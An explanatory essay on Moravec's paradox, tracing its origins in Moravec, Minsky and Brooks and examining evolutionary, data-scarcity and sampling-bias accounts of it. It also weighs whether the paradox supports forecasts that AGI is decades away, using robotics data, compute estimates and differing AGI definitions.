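# Moravec's paradox as an argument that AGI is far off

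## What Moravec, Minsky and Brooks observed

Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers match adults at reasoning tasks more easily than they match small children at seeing, moving and handling things. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made related observations around the same time. Chess is a clear example of the paradox. Moravec reported in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that played at the level of the world's top hundred players, provided that someone typed in the moves. Roboticists had only a complicated and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces on an ordinary board.

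Some sceptics of short timelines have since cited Moravec's paradox as a reason to think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is decades away, though Moravec himself was optimistic about dates. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. AGI means AI that matches people across the full range of tasks, but definitions differ on whether physical tasks count. Some people would require a machine that can cook in a stranger's kitchen, while others would require only one that can do any job a person does at a computer.

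### Programs that reasoned, robots that barely moved

Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to get computers to do as well as adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He had worked on those two problems for well over a decade. At Stanford he worked with the Cart, a wheeled robot that carried a television camera and was steered remotely by a mainframe computer. The Cart could get through a cluttered room, but *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) reports that it rolled one metre at a time, then stood for about fifteen minutes while the computer processed the camera images. Twenty such steps took about five hours, which was as long as the batteries lasted. Neptune, a later robot at Carnegie Mellon, cut the crossing to under an hour.

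Shakey, a robot that the research institute SRI ran around 1970, shows both halves of the paradox. Its planning program, STRIPS, worked well. It combined basic actions, each defined by the conditions it required and the effects it had, into plans such as finding a ramp, pushing it against a platform, driving up, and pushing a block off. The vision program needed about an hour to find a block and a ramp, and it worked only in simple scenes with nothing but clean walls and a few large, smooth objects.

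In his 1984 essay, Moravec points out that the kind of computer that needed five hours to drive the Cart across a room also ran expert systems (programs that reason in one narrow specialty) at about human speed, and did arithmetic millions of times faster than a person. The gap therefore cannot be explained by the reasoning programs having better computers.

The reasoning programs and the robots were less comparable than the slogan suggests, though. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, notes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that STRIPS is the sort of thing Moravec meant by reasoning, and that such programs work only in closed domains with fully specified rules. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Minsky had described another example, Daniel Bobrow's 1965 program, which could solve some of the algebra word problems that high-school students find hard. It used tricks, such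 as treating "is" as "equals", and had no information linking "age" or "old" to time. A person had already reduced these problems to a few clean sentences, whereas the robots started from a camera image, an array of up to a million numbers with nothing in it labelled as a door or a teacup.

In 1991 Moravec wrote that AI programs showed no common sense at all, and that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. He had already given a broader list of weaknesses than the one in his famous sentence. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he wrote that computers are "at their worst trying to do the things most natural to humans". His examples were seeing, hearing, language and common-sense reasoning, so only two of the four involve the senses and none involves movement.

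### What Minsky and Brooks added

Minsky came to the subject in the late 1960s, when he and Seymour Papert set out to combine a mechanical hand, a television camera and a computer into a robot that could build towers from toy blocks. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) recalls that this took several years and hundreds of small programs. Some found the edges of the blocks, and others recognised the robot's own hand. When these did not work well, the group added programs that used touch sensors in the fingertips to check what the camera had found. Planning also turned out to require rules that seem too obvious to mention, such as not taking a block out of the tower to put it on top. The project left Minsky wondering whether a thousand "microskills" would be enough for a child to fill a pail with sand.

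Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Elsewhere in the book he gives a reason: consciousness mostly comes into play when other systems in the mind start to fail, so people notice simple processes that work badly and overlook complex ones that work perfectly. If so, a person's feeling that a task is simple is poor evidence about the machinery it needs. This applies to common sense as much as to walking. In the 1982 essay Minsky had gone further, claiming that anyone who can follow an ordinary conversation already has most of the mental power of the greatest thinkers. On that view, a machine that really understood ordinary talk would be most of the way to AGI, even if it couldn't handle physical objects.

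Brooks turned the observation into a research programme. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that AI researchers should build complete creatures, very simple ones at first, and get each to cope with the real world before attempting anything like reasoning. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) bases the programme on what Brooks calls the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world, and so must get its knowledge through sensors rather than typed input and express its goals through motors. He wrote that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot that senses the right things often enough does not need an internal description that can go out of date.

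Herbert, one of the robots from his laboratory, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans off people's desks. None of its behaviour-producing modules communicated internally with any other. One module found a can and lined the robot up with it. The arm began to search when its own module detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the robot would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

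Critics asked how such robots would ever do anything harder. Brooks replied that it is unfair to deny an elephant "intelligence worth studying just because it does not play chess". He thought reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine could move and sense, because those abilities had taken evolution so much longer to produce. But he granted that neither his approach nor the older one seemed close to human-level intelligence, and that each relied on the hope that it would scale up. Oren Etzioni, in a reply titled *Intelligence without Robots*, accepted the goal of studying complete agents in real environments but denied that this required robots. He argued that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that experiments in them are cheaper and take less effort.

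### The narrow version, the broad version and the forecast

The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker gave the idea its popular form in *The Language Instinct* (1994), where he wrote that the lesson of AI research so far was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". This goes well beyond what Moravec claimed in 1988, which was that adult-level test-taking or checkers is easier for computers than a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Moravec's claim is the narrow version of the paradox. The broad version is that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, and the reverse. Only the broad version gives a reason to think that practising law or running a company will be easy for AI, but anyone who holds it has to explain every task that people and machines both find easy, or both find hard.

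People who cite the paradox also tend to conflate an observation, an explanation and a forecast. The observation is about what programs and robots could do by the 1980s, and the timings of the Cart and Shakey support it. The usual explanation is that evolution has had far longer to perfect sight and movement than abstract thought, but a reader can accept the observation and doubt the explanation. The forecast is that physical skills will remain hard for machines for a long time, which requires a further assumption about how fast machines improve. Pinker moved within a few lines from the observation to a forecast that machines would threaten stock analysts, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades.

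### Moravec's own dates

Moravec got his rate of improvement from the price of computing. He believed that robots saw and moved badly mainly because their computers were far too weak, and he tried to estimate how much more power they needed. His fullest estimate is in Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. It starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs already did a similar job.

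Moravec estimated that a human retina delivers about a million detections of edges and motion per image, at about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or one billion instructions a second, which is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

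The last multiplication is the shaky one because it assumes that brain tissue does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10 trillion. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains that he changed to volume because neurons tend to be much larger in the brain than in the retina. The neuron counts in the 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give a multiplier of 1,000 and an answer one hundredth as large.

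Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the chess-playing power of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. The estimate is consistent with that result if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec called this plausible but had no measurement of it, so the check is weak.

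A hundredfold error would shift the date by less than seven years if computers kept doubling in performance every twelve months, the pace Moravec estimated for the late 1990s. He expected machines to make economic sense as substitutes for people once a brain's worth of computing cost about $1,000. He thought this would happen in the 2020s, and that home computers would reach the full 100 million MIPS before 2030.

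Hardware was only the precondition. Moravec compared the skills themselves to a landscape under a rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memory are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the high peaks. Computers had reached the foothills by 1998, and he expected the peaks to be submerged within another half century, by about 2048. The paradox concerns the order in which computers acquire these skills and doesn't determine how quickly they do so.

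Moravec also answered readers who saw fifty years of slow progress as evidence against him. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, barely enough for an insect, because researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful over the same period. Robin Hanson challenged this explanation in an exchange that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998) published. If the typical researcher's computer sets the pace, he asked, would it not help to give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest?

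Moravec had been giving dates for twenty years by then, and they moved.

| Forecast | Computing needed to match a brain | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec in 1978 | A million times a typical computer | "Truly smart machines by 2010" |
| Moravec in 1984 | A million times a medium-sized computer | Human equivalence in twenty years, so about 2004 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 trillion operations a second | That much in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
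| Moravec in 1991 | 10 trillion operations a second | Reasoning robots in 2030–2040; able to replace people in every essential task from 2050 |
| Moravec in 1998 | 100 trillion instructions a second | Hardware before 2030; the last human skills by about 2048 |

Moravec's predicted date moved later partly because he assumed slower progress. In 1984 he assumed that computing per dollar improved a thousandfold every decade, and in 1991 a thousandfold every twenty years. A millionfold gap closes in twenty years at the faster rate and in forty at the slower one. He based the 2010 date more loosely on an analogy with evolution. In his account, electronic switching came by 1920, computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980, which suggested to him one more step of thirty years.

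Like Moravec, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned from estimates of the brain's processing power. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Moravec's method stayed much the same over the years, but his estimates went from seeming too pessimistic to other AI researchers to seeming too optimistic. In his 2004 note, he recalls that they looked "horribly pessimistic" in the early 1970s, because his adviser John McCarthy and others held that existing computers were already powerful enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. By 1998 he was arguing against veterans of the field who thought a few centuries more believable than a few decades.

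Moravec's least accurate predictions were about robots. In 1984 he expected them to have fair motor and perceptual competence in less than a decade, because shrews and hummingbirds manage with nervous systems a ten-thousandth the size of a human's. In 1991 he tentatively predicted that a general-purpose robot with roughly the brainpower of a reptile would arrive between 2000 and 2010, but none did. He thought that with the right software it would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients.

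## Why physical skills might be harder, and whether the pattern is real

Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. He wrote in *Mind Children*, in a passage Narayanan quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain contain "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, abstract thought feels difficult only because people are still bad at it.

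In *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks based his optimism about machine reasoning on a similar timetable. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates about 550 million years ago. Humans in roughly their present form appeared only about 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago.

In his 1984 essay, Moravec had already argued that people do arithmetic with neurons that evolved for other purposes. About a thousand neurons, a hundred-millionth of the brain, could add a thousand numbers a second if rewired as an adding circuit. A whole brain rewired this way would add 100,000 times faster than a computer of the time. Moravec argued that vision and muscle control already use large parts of the nervous system about that efficiently. Computers therefore beat people at arithmetic and other tasks the brain does inefficiently, but lose at vision and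 movement.

If a skill's age is what matters, machines should take longest to match the oldest skills. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) gives basic communication as an exception. This skill is quite old, yet computers pass information to each other far faster than people can.

### Old skills that were worth improving

Erdil responds by adding a second condition. Natural selection refines a skill thoroughly only if the skill is old and improving it helps an animal survive and reproduce. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal that communicates well gains little when the rest of its species communicates badly. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent for selection to have refined it thoroughly, because selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance, which is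 highly valuable to bacteria in a laboratory, can take hundreds of generations to become common.

The argument assumes that evolution had room to keep improving sight and movement. If it had found a near-optimal design early, the extra time would have added little. Erdil takes AI's weak performance on some tasks as a sign that evolution did keep improving these abilities, though he grants that this is not decisive. The reasoning is nearly circular, since that weak performance is what the theory is meant to explain.

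Erdil also corrects the idea that the brain inherits a billion years of experience. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Listing their strengths at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. (Erdil's figure of 400 megabytes looks low.) The genome is therefore more than 100,000 times too small to hold that list.

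The genome can hold a plan for the brain's layout, a method of learning and some basic instincts. On this account, evolution produced a good learner, and each person learns to see and walk more or less from scratch. But the size comparison doesn't show how much is innate. A foal walks within hours of birth, so compact genetic instructions can evidently specify a good deal of motor skill.

The next step is to estimate how much computing a lifetime of learning involves. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and Erdil counts each firing as roughly one FLOP (one arithmetic operation on a computer). On that count, the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The bottom of that range matches Moravec's 1998 estimate. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so the total by that age is between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

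AI developers already use that much computing. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, dates the first training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP to about 2023. If the estimate for the brain is roughly right, Moravec's original explanation for clumsy robots, that computers were too weak, no longer applies. Erdil infers that the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks, because the leading AI systems use at least as much computing as a brain and far more data. But that data is mostly text and images, so a robot that can't button a shirt may lack either good algorithms or enough examples of buttoning.

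Erdil's 2024 essay offers a rough way to guess which skills evolution has refined most. Selection tends to remove variation in traits that matter for survival. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. So Erdil suggests comparing the median person with the best performers after equal training, and expecting machines to take over first where the gap is widest. This gap also explains why the pattern seems paradoxical, since people call a task hard when the best performers are far better than they are. Chess seems harder than speaking, and speaking harder than controlling one's muscles, but Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse.

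The rule is difficult to check because researchers seldom have measurements of people who have trained for the same length of time. It is misleading without a control for training time. For example, concert violinists are enormously better than the median person, but much of the difference is practice. Erdil presents the rule as one signal among many and combines it with his other criteria to rank jobs by how soon AI will automate them.

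### What the web leaves out

Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, puts more weight on data. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the paradox as "a statement about the challenges of data sparsity". Language models learn from what people write, and nobody posts instructions on how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and no one could put it into words. Minsky had made much the same point, that people notice little of what their minds do best.

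Written instructions would not be enough even if they existed, just as a violin teacher's explanations only get a pupil started. The company therefore trains vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and instructions and output robot movements. It hopes that a model with enough varied physical experience will need only a few hours of examples to learn a new task.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates the size of the shortage in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). He says a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, reports that the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Twenty trillion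 tokens make about 15 trillion words, which would take someone about 114,000 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute.

Robots need video paired with a record of the motor commands that produced each movement. One source is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely while it records the position of every joint. In August 2025, the largest such dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of activity, which many robots had taken just under a year to collect. He remarked that at that rate, a general-purpose robot was 100,000 years away.

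That rate has already changed. Xiaomi (2026) trained a robot model on 100,000 hours of data from people handling objects with recording devices instead of robots, and added more than 7,200 hours from real robots in homes. The human data alone amounts to about 11 years of activity, which would cut the gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 9,000. Goldberg himself reports that package-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years. But those machines only sort packages, so their data covers much less than 22 years of varied housework would.

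Hours are a poor measure of robot training data, as Peng Pai, co-founder of a Chinese robotics company, argued in a panel discussion published as Huxiu's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026). He added that many of the industry's targets, such as a million hours, are converted from language models' token counts, and no one can yet confirm or refute the conversions. A robot might learn almost nothing from 100 kilometres of empty road, he said, but more from a single plastic bag at a market crossing, because its laser sensor and camera may give conflicting readings on whether the bag is an obstacle.

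The data explanation also doesn't easily account for the skills of Moravec's one-year-old, who has had only one year of experience, while Xiaomi's model had eleven times as much. The comparison is not quite fair, since the child practises with her own body and feels what she touches. But it suggests that scarce data is only part of the problem, and that machines also need far more data than children do, as one would expect from Erdil's account of evolution.

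The availability of training data explains why robots walk better than they handle objects. Evolutionary age alone implies the opposite, since animals walked long before any of them had hands that could fasten a button. In *Marketing's Paradox*, an article from the robotics trade association A3, Goldberg calls the mobility of humanoid robots "really, really good" but says their dexterity is still far behind. He explains in his editorial that simulators produce useful training data for walking and even backflips, but are unreliable for handling objects, where friction and tiny deformations matter and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot yet recover precise finger movements from it.

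The explanations also imply different forecasts. Nobody can speed up evolution, and a search for better learning algorithms might take any length of time, but companies can pay for data. Goldberg recommends putting robots to work now on limited jobs such as sorting parcels, using conventional engineering to make them reliable, so that they earn money while collecting data.

### Has anyone checked?

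These explanations assume that the pattern is real, but Narayanan doubts that it is. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), he argues that no one has ever tested the paradox. A test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plot one against the other.

It is hard to test whether the pattern is real because the result depends on which tasks are sampled. Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is. Programmers deal with thousands of these, but nobody writes papers about them. Others are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or predicting stock prices, and most serious researchers avoid them. Attention goes to tasks where people and machines differ. Football is a good test of progress because it is easy for people and hard for AI, while searching the web makes a useful product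 because AI finds it easier than people do. Someone who looks only at these last two groups will see a strong negative relationship between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines, whether or not one exists across all tasks.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 of each of four kinds, and researchers notice only 5 tasks from each of the two kinds they find dull.

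| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25 tasks, 5 noticed | 25 tasks, all noticed |
| Hard for people | 25 tasks, all noticed | 25 tasks, 5 noticed |

Across all 100 tasks the correlation is zero, so knowing that a task is hard for people doesn't help predict whether it is hard for AI. Among the 60 tasks that researchers notice, every row and column adds up to 30, so the correlation is (5 × 5 − 25 × 25) ÷ (30 × 30), or about −0.67. If researchers noticed none of the dull tasks, the correlation would be −1.

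This proves that selection could produce the pattern, but not that it did. Nobody knows how many tasks belong in each box, and it isn't clear how to count them, since driving could count as one task or a thousand.

The argument damages the broad version of the paradox, which is a claim about tasks in general. It does much less damage to the narrow version, because the Cart needed five hours to cross a room whichever other tasks are sampled. Erdil doesn't need the broad version either, since he says only that how hard a task is for humans is at best a weak guide to how hard it is for machines, which is compatible with the two being uncorrelated.

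### Problems that stay hard

One of Narayanan's examples of tasks that are hard for both humans and AI needs an update. He cites the thousands of known NP-complete problems and says there are strong mathematical reasons to think AI will always find them hard. Solutions to these problems are quick to check, and a fast method for solving any one of them would give a fast method for all. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. Most experts believe it does not, but *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists their reasons as the failure of many attempts to find one, the sweeping consequences of success, and personal opinion.

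In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT. This problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some fixed positive number. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the AI found an algorithm whose exponent grows only about as fast as n × log log n ÷ √(log n). For large enough n, that is less than cn however small c is, which contradicts the hypothesis.

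The algorithm has no practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. It also gives no faster method for other NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. P versus NP remains open, and a related result went the other way. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs in November that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the belief that P differs from NP.

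NP-completeness is a weak example because it concerns a problem's worst cases, while people usually want a good answer to an ordinary case. Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that we are running out of real-world problems that still need a fast method for everything in NP.

But many tasks are hard for both humans and AI. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes OpenAI's release in October of solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics, and adds that AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it tried. The boundaries between the groups therefore move quickly, and any correlation would hold only for the date it was measured.

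### Closed and open tasks

Narayanan instead draws the line between closed and open domains. In a closed domain such as chess, a program can play millions of games and learn at once who won. In an open domain such as law, it can write millions of arguments but has no quick and accurate way to learn which are good. In medicine, the limit may be how much anyone knows. He also suspects that abstract reasoning is not a separate skill that a machine could master without the older abilities beneath it. Moravec's own passage gives this view some support, since he wrote that reasoning works only because sensorimotor knowledge underlies it.

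This distinction does apply to the narrow version. Checkers is a closed task and acting in a cluttered room is an open one, so Moravec may have been comparing closed tasks with open ones as much as reasoning with movement. Factory robots support this reading. Moravec observed in 1984 that an arm on an assembly line meets nearly identical conditions again and again, which favours specialised methods over general ones, and robots weld car bodies well even though welding is physical work. Common sense involves no movement, yet the programs of the 1980s had none. But most physical tasks outside a factory are open, so the two accounts often lead to the same prediction.

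The versions of the paradox make different predictions about open-ended mental work such as science, where the broad version predicts quick success for AI. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* blames the broad version for exaggerated fears of superhuman reasoning. Narayanan thinks it also gives false comfort about robots. Researchers cited computer vision as a standard example of the paradox until the field's advance in 2012.

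## How the paradox is used to argue that AGI is far off

Arguments that AGI is far off because of Moravec's paradox start from the premise that machines will long struggle with sensorimotor skill, the ability to perceive their surroundings and control a body in them. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) firmly expects the dexterity of deployed robots to remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

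To conclude that AGI is far off, sceptics need a premise beyond the clumsiness of robots, because a machine that cannot button a shirt might still do everything else a person does. Some define AGI to include physical work, and others hold that general intelligence can develop only through dealing with the physical world. Erdil argues that the paradox also applies to much of the work people do at a computer, and will make that work slow and expensive to automate.

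### Definitions with and without hands

If AGI must do everything people do, it arrives only when AI masters the last of those tasks, so adding a task may delay it. The forecasting site Metaculus has a well-known question about when someone will announce the first general AI system. Most of its conditions concern conversation, knowledge and programming, but one requires the system to assemble a complicated model car from human-readable instructions, given suitable robot hardware. Anyone who expects robot hands to be too clumsy for this until 2040 must answer 2040 or later, however well AI does at everything else.

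Other definitions of AGI don't require physical skill. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. It counts physical ability as a gain in generality but not as a requirement. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognitive ability and deliberately exclude motor skills.

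Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires AGI only to match most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He judges Anthropic's newest models to be "almost" AGI by that standard, though they still fall well behind people in important parts of many tasks. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's Greg Brockman had gone further in September by saying that AGI was here. A person could agree with both men and still forecast 2040 on the Metaculus question.

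The argument from definition is valid, but the date it gives may not be the one that matters, because AI could transform research and the economy long before it can build a model car. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimates what the world pays for remote work, defined as jobs that people can do entirely through a computer. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that can be done from home account for 46% of wages, so these jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.

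One reply is that physical bottlenecks would hold the economy back anyway. Erdil makes a version of this argument in a podcast with Barnett, then his colleague at Epoch AI. He says that mathematics is one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks, so automating it alone would not produce a wave of exotic technologies. His argument is persuasive about mathematics, but much less so about an AI that could do all $20 trillion worth of remote work.

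### Does intelligence have to start with the physical world?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that human-level AI requires an understanding of the physical world that text cannot provide. Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, drew on Moravec's paradox in a speech in Paris. He said that language, like chess and Go, had turned out to be relatively easy for machines.

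LeCun has since left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative to large language models (LLMs), so he now has a commercial interest in the argument. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports a more recent version of his argument. LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code, but LeCun called them "completely useless" for real signals such as video or readings from industrial sensors. In his view, that is why there are no domestic robots or cars that can drive themselves everywhere, and why machines can't do what a ten-year-old, or even a cat, can.

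LeCun blames the training method, not the lack of a body. An LLM learns by predicting the next word, which is manageable because there are only so many words to choose from. Predicting video pixel by pixel is unmanageable because most of what happens in the physical world is unpredictable. No model can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, so video generators produce plausible movement instead. LeCun's alternative, called JEPA, turns video into an abstract description that leaves out the unpredictable detail, and makes predictions about that description. The aim is a world model, which takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts what will happen next. A machine could then compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

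LeCun also argues that text is a limited source of knowledge. He puts the public text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes and says that a child takes in about as much through the eyes by the age of four. Over about 16,000 waking hours, that is about 1.7 million bytes a second. But by LeCun's own account a good learner discards most of that detail, so the raw count is a poor measure of how much the child learns. Blind children also grow up with ordinary intelligence, to which LeCun replies that they get their data through touch.

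LeCun gives no date for human-level AI. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him saying that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path towards it. That would put human-level AI some time after early 2031. He expects a long wait because AI has proved harder than researchers thought throughout its 70-year history. The claim that LLMs are a dead end does not by itself imply a long timeline, because LeCun's argument would be compatible with a short one if someone got world models to work next year.

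Other researchers doubt that world models are much of a departure from earlier AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Brodsky that AI had used them since the 1950s. He added that a single detailed model makes planning intractable. People use many models at different levels of abstraction, he said, so they can plan a holiday without working out 800 million muscle activations in advance. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington thought it realistic that AI systems would develop their own world models, but said nobody yet knew how.

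In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks keeps his forecast that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog will arrive no earlier than 2048. He doesn't expect any robot before 2050 to understand people's existence the way a six-year-old does. Both dates are lower limits, not best guesses, and 2050 is his cutoff for anything he doesn't expect to live to see, since he turns 95 just before it begins. He set both limits before LLMs became prominent. He had correctly predicted that AI's next big thing would come no earlier than 2023, but he admits he had no idea it would be LLMs.

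The success of LLMs is hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence depends on physical experience. Alan Turing suggested in 1948 that a machine should "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself, though he thought this too hard for the technology of the day. Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis of 1990 held that an intelligent system must get its knowledge through sensors. Yet in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), he calls LLMs "self-contained language machines" that lack the real-world grounding everyone had expected them to need. He writes that this was "head spinning" for most researchers, including himself.

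Someone who still believes in grounding can answer that LLMs get it indirectly, from the people who wrote the text, who had bodies. Brooks also notes that LLMs still tend strongly to make things up. But the claim that grounding can be indirect gives little support to a long timeline, because if a machine can get much of its knowledge of the physical world second-hand, capable robots don't have to come before AGI.

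### The cost of automating desk work

Erdil's argument would apply even if AGI needed no body. He expects the paradox to slow the automation of remote work, because that work also draws on abilities that nearly everyone has and that evolution has probably refined. In the podcast he lists agency, common sense and adapting a plan when circumstances change. His example, from early 2025, was Anthropic's model Claude playing *Pokémon*. Claude had been trained on so many walkthroughs that it could have told a stuck player what to do, but it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave.

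Erdil writes that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at agentic work, in which an AI takes many steps on its own. His example of agentic work is Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that researches questions online. He expects AI to become slower and more expensive as people give it longer tasks and tasks that involve images. He thinks that when AI can first do all remote work, it will need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do that work now.

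Erdil then estimates when so much computing might exist. If present trends continue for 20 years, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ FLOP a year, or about 10²⁶ FLOP per second. He counts one brain as 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so this equals 100 billion brains, about twelve times the number of people alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together provided about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, or four million brains.

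The threshold is high, since most of the world's eight billion people don't do remote work. The implied growth is also slower than in recent years. Going from 4 × 10²¹ to 10²⁶ in 20 years requires growth of about 1.7-fold a year, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Capacity for agentic work, which also depends on memory and the links between chips, had grown 4.6-fold. At 2.6-fold a year from the end of 2024, chips would match every human brain on Earth in about eight years, though companies may not be willing to pay for that much growth.

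In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate from memory-chip shipments that the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run the most capable models day and night for as many total hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees work. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The estimate suggests that chips may stop being the obstacle well before the 2040s, but it doesn't account for the quality of the work.

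Erdil's median forecast is that full automation of remote work will take about 20 years, and he gives a 30% chance that it happens within ten. He bases this forecast on revenue as well as chips. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach his $20 trillion figure in seven or eight years. He expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

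Revenue has surprised him before. In the podcast he recalls guessing in November 2023 that leading AI companies might make $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026, having tripled in a year. The slowdown may still come, but it had not reached OpenAI by then.

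Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If the same held for agentic work, a task that cost as much as a person's wages when AI could first do it would cost about a thirteenth as much a year later. Cost would then delay the automation of each task by a year or two rather than decades. But the benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, the kinds of task Erdil already expected AI to do cheaply.

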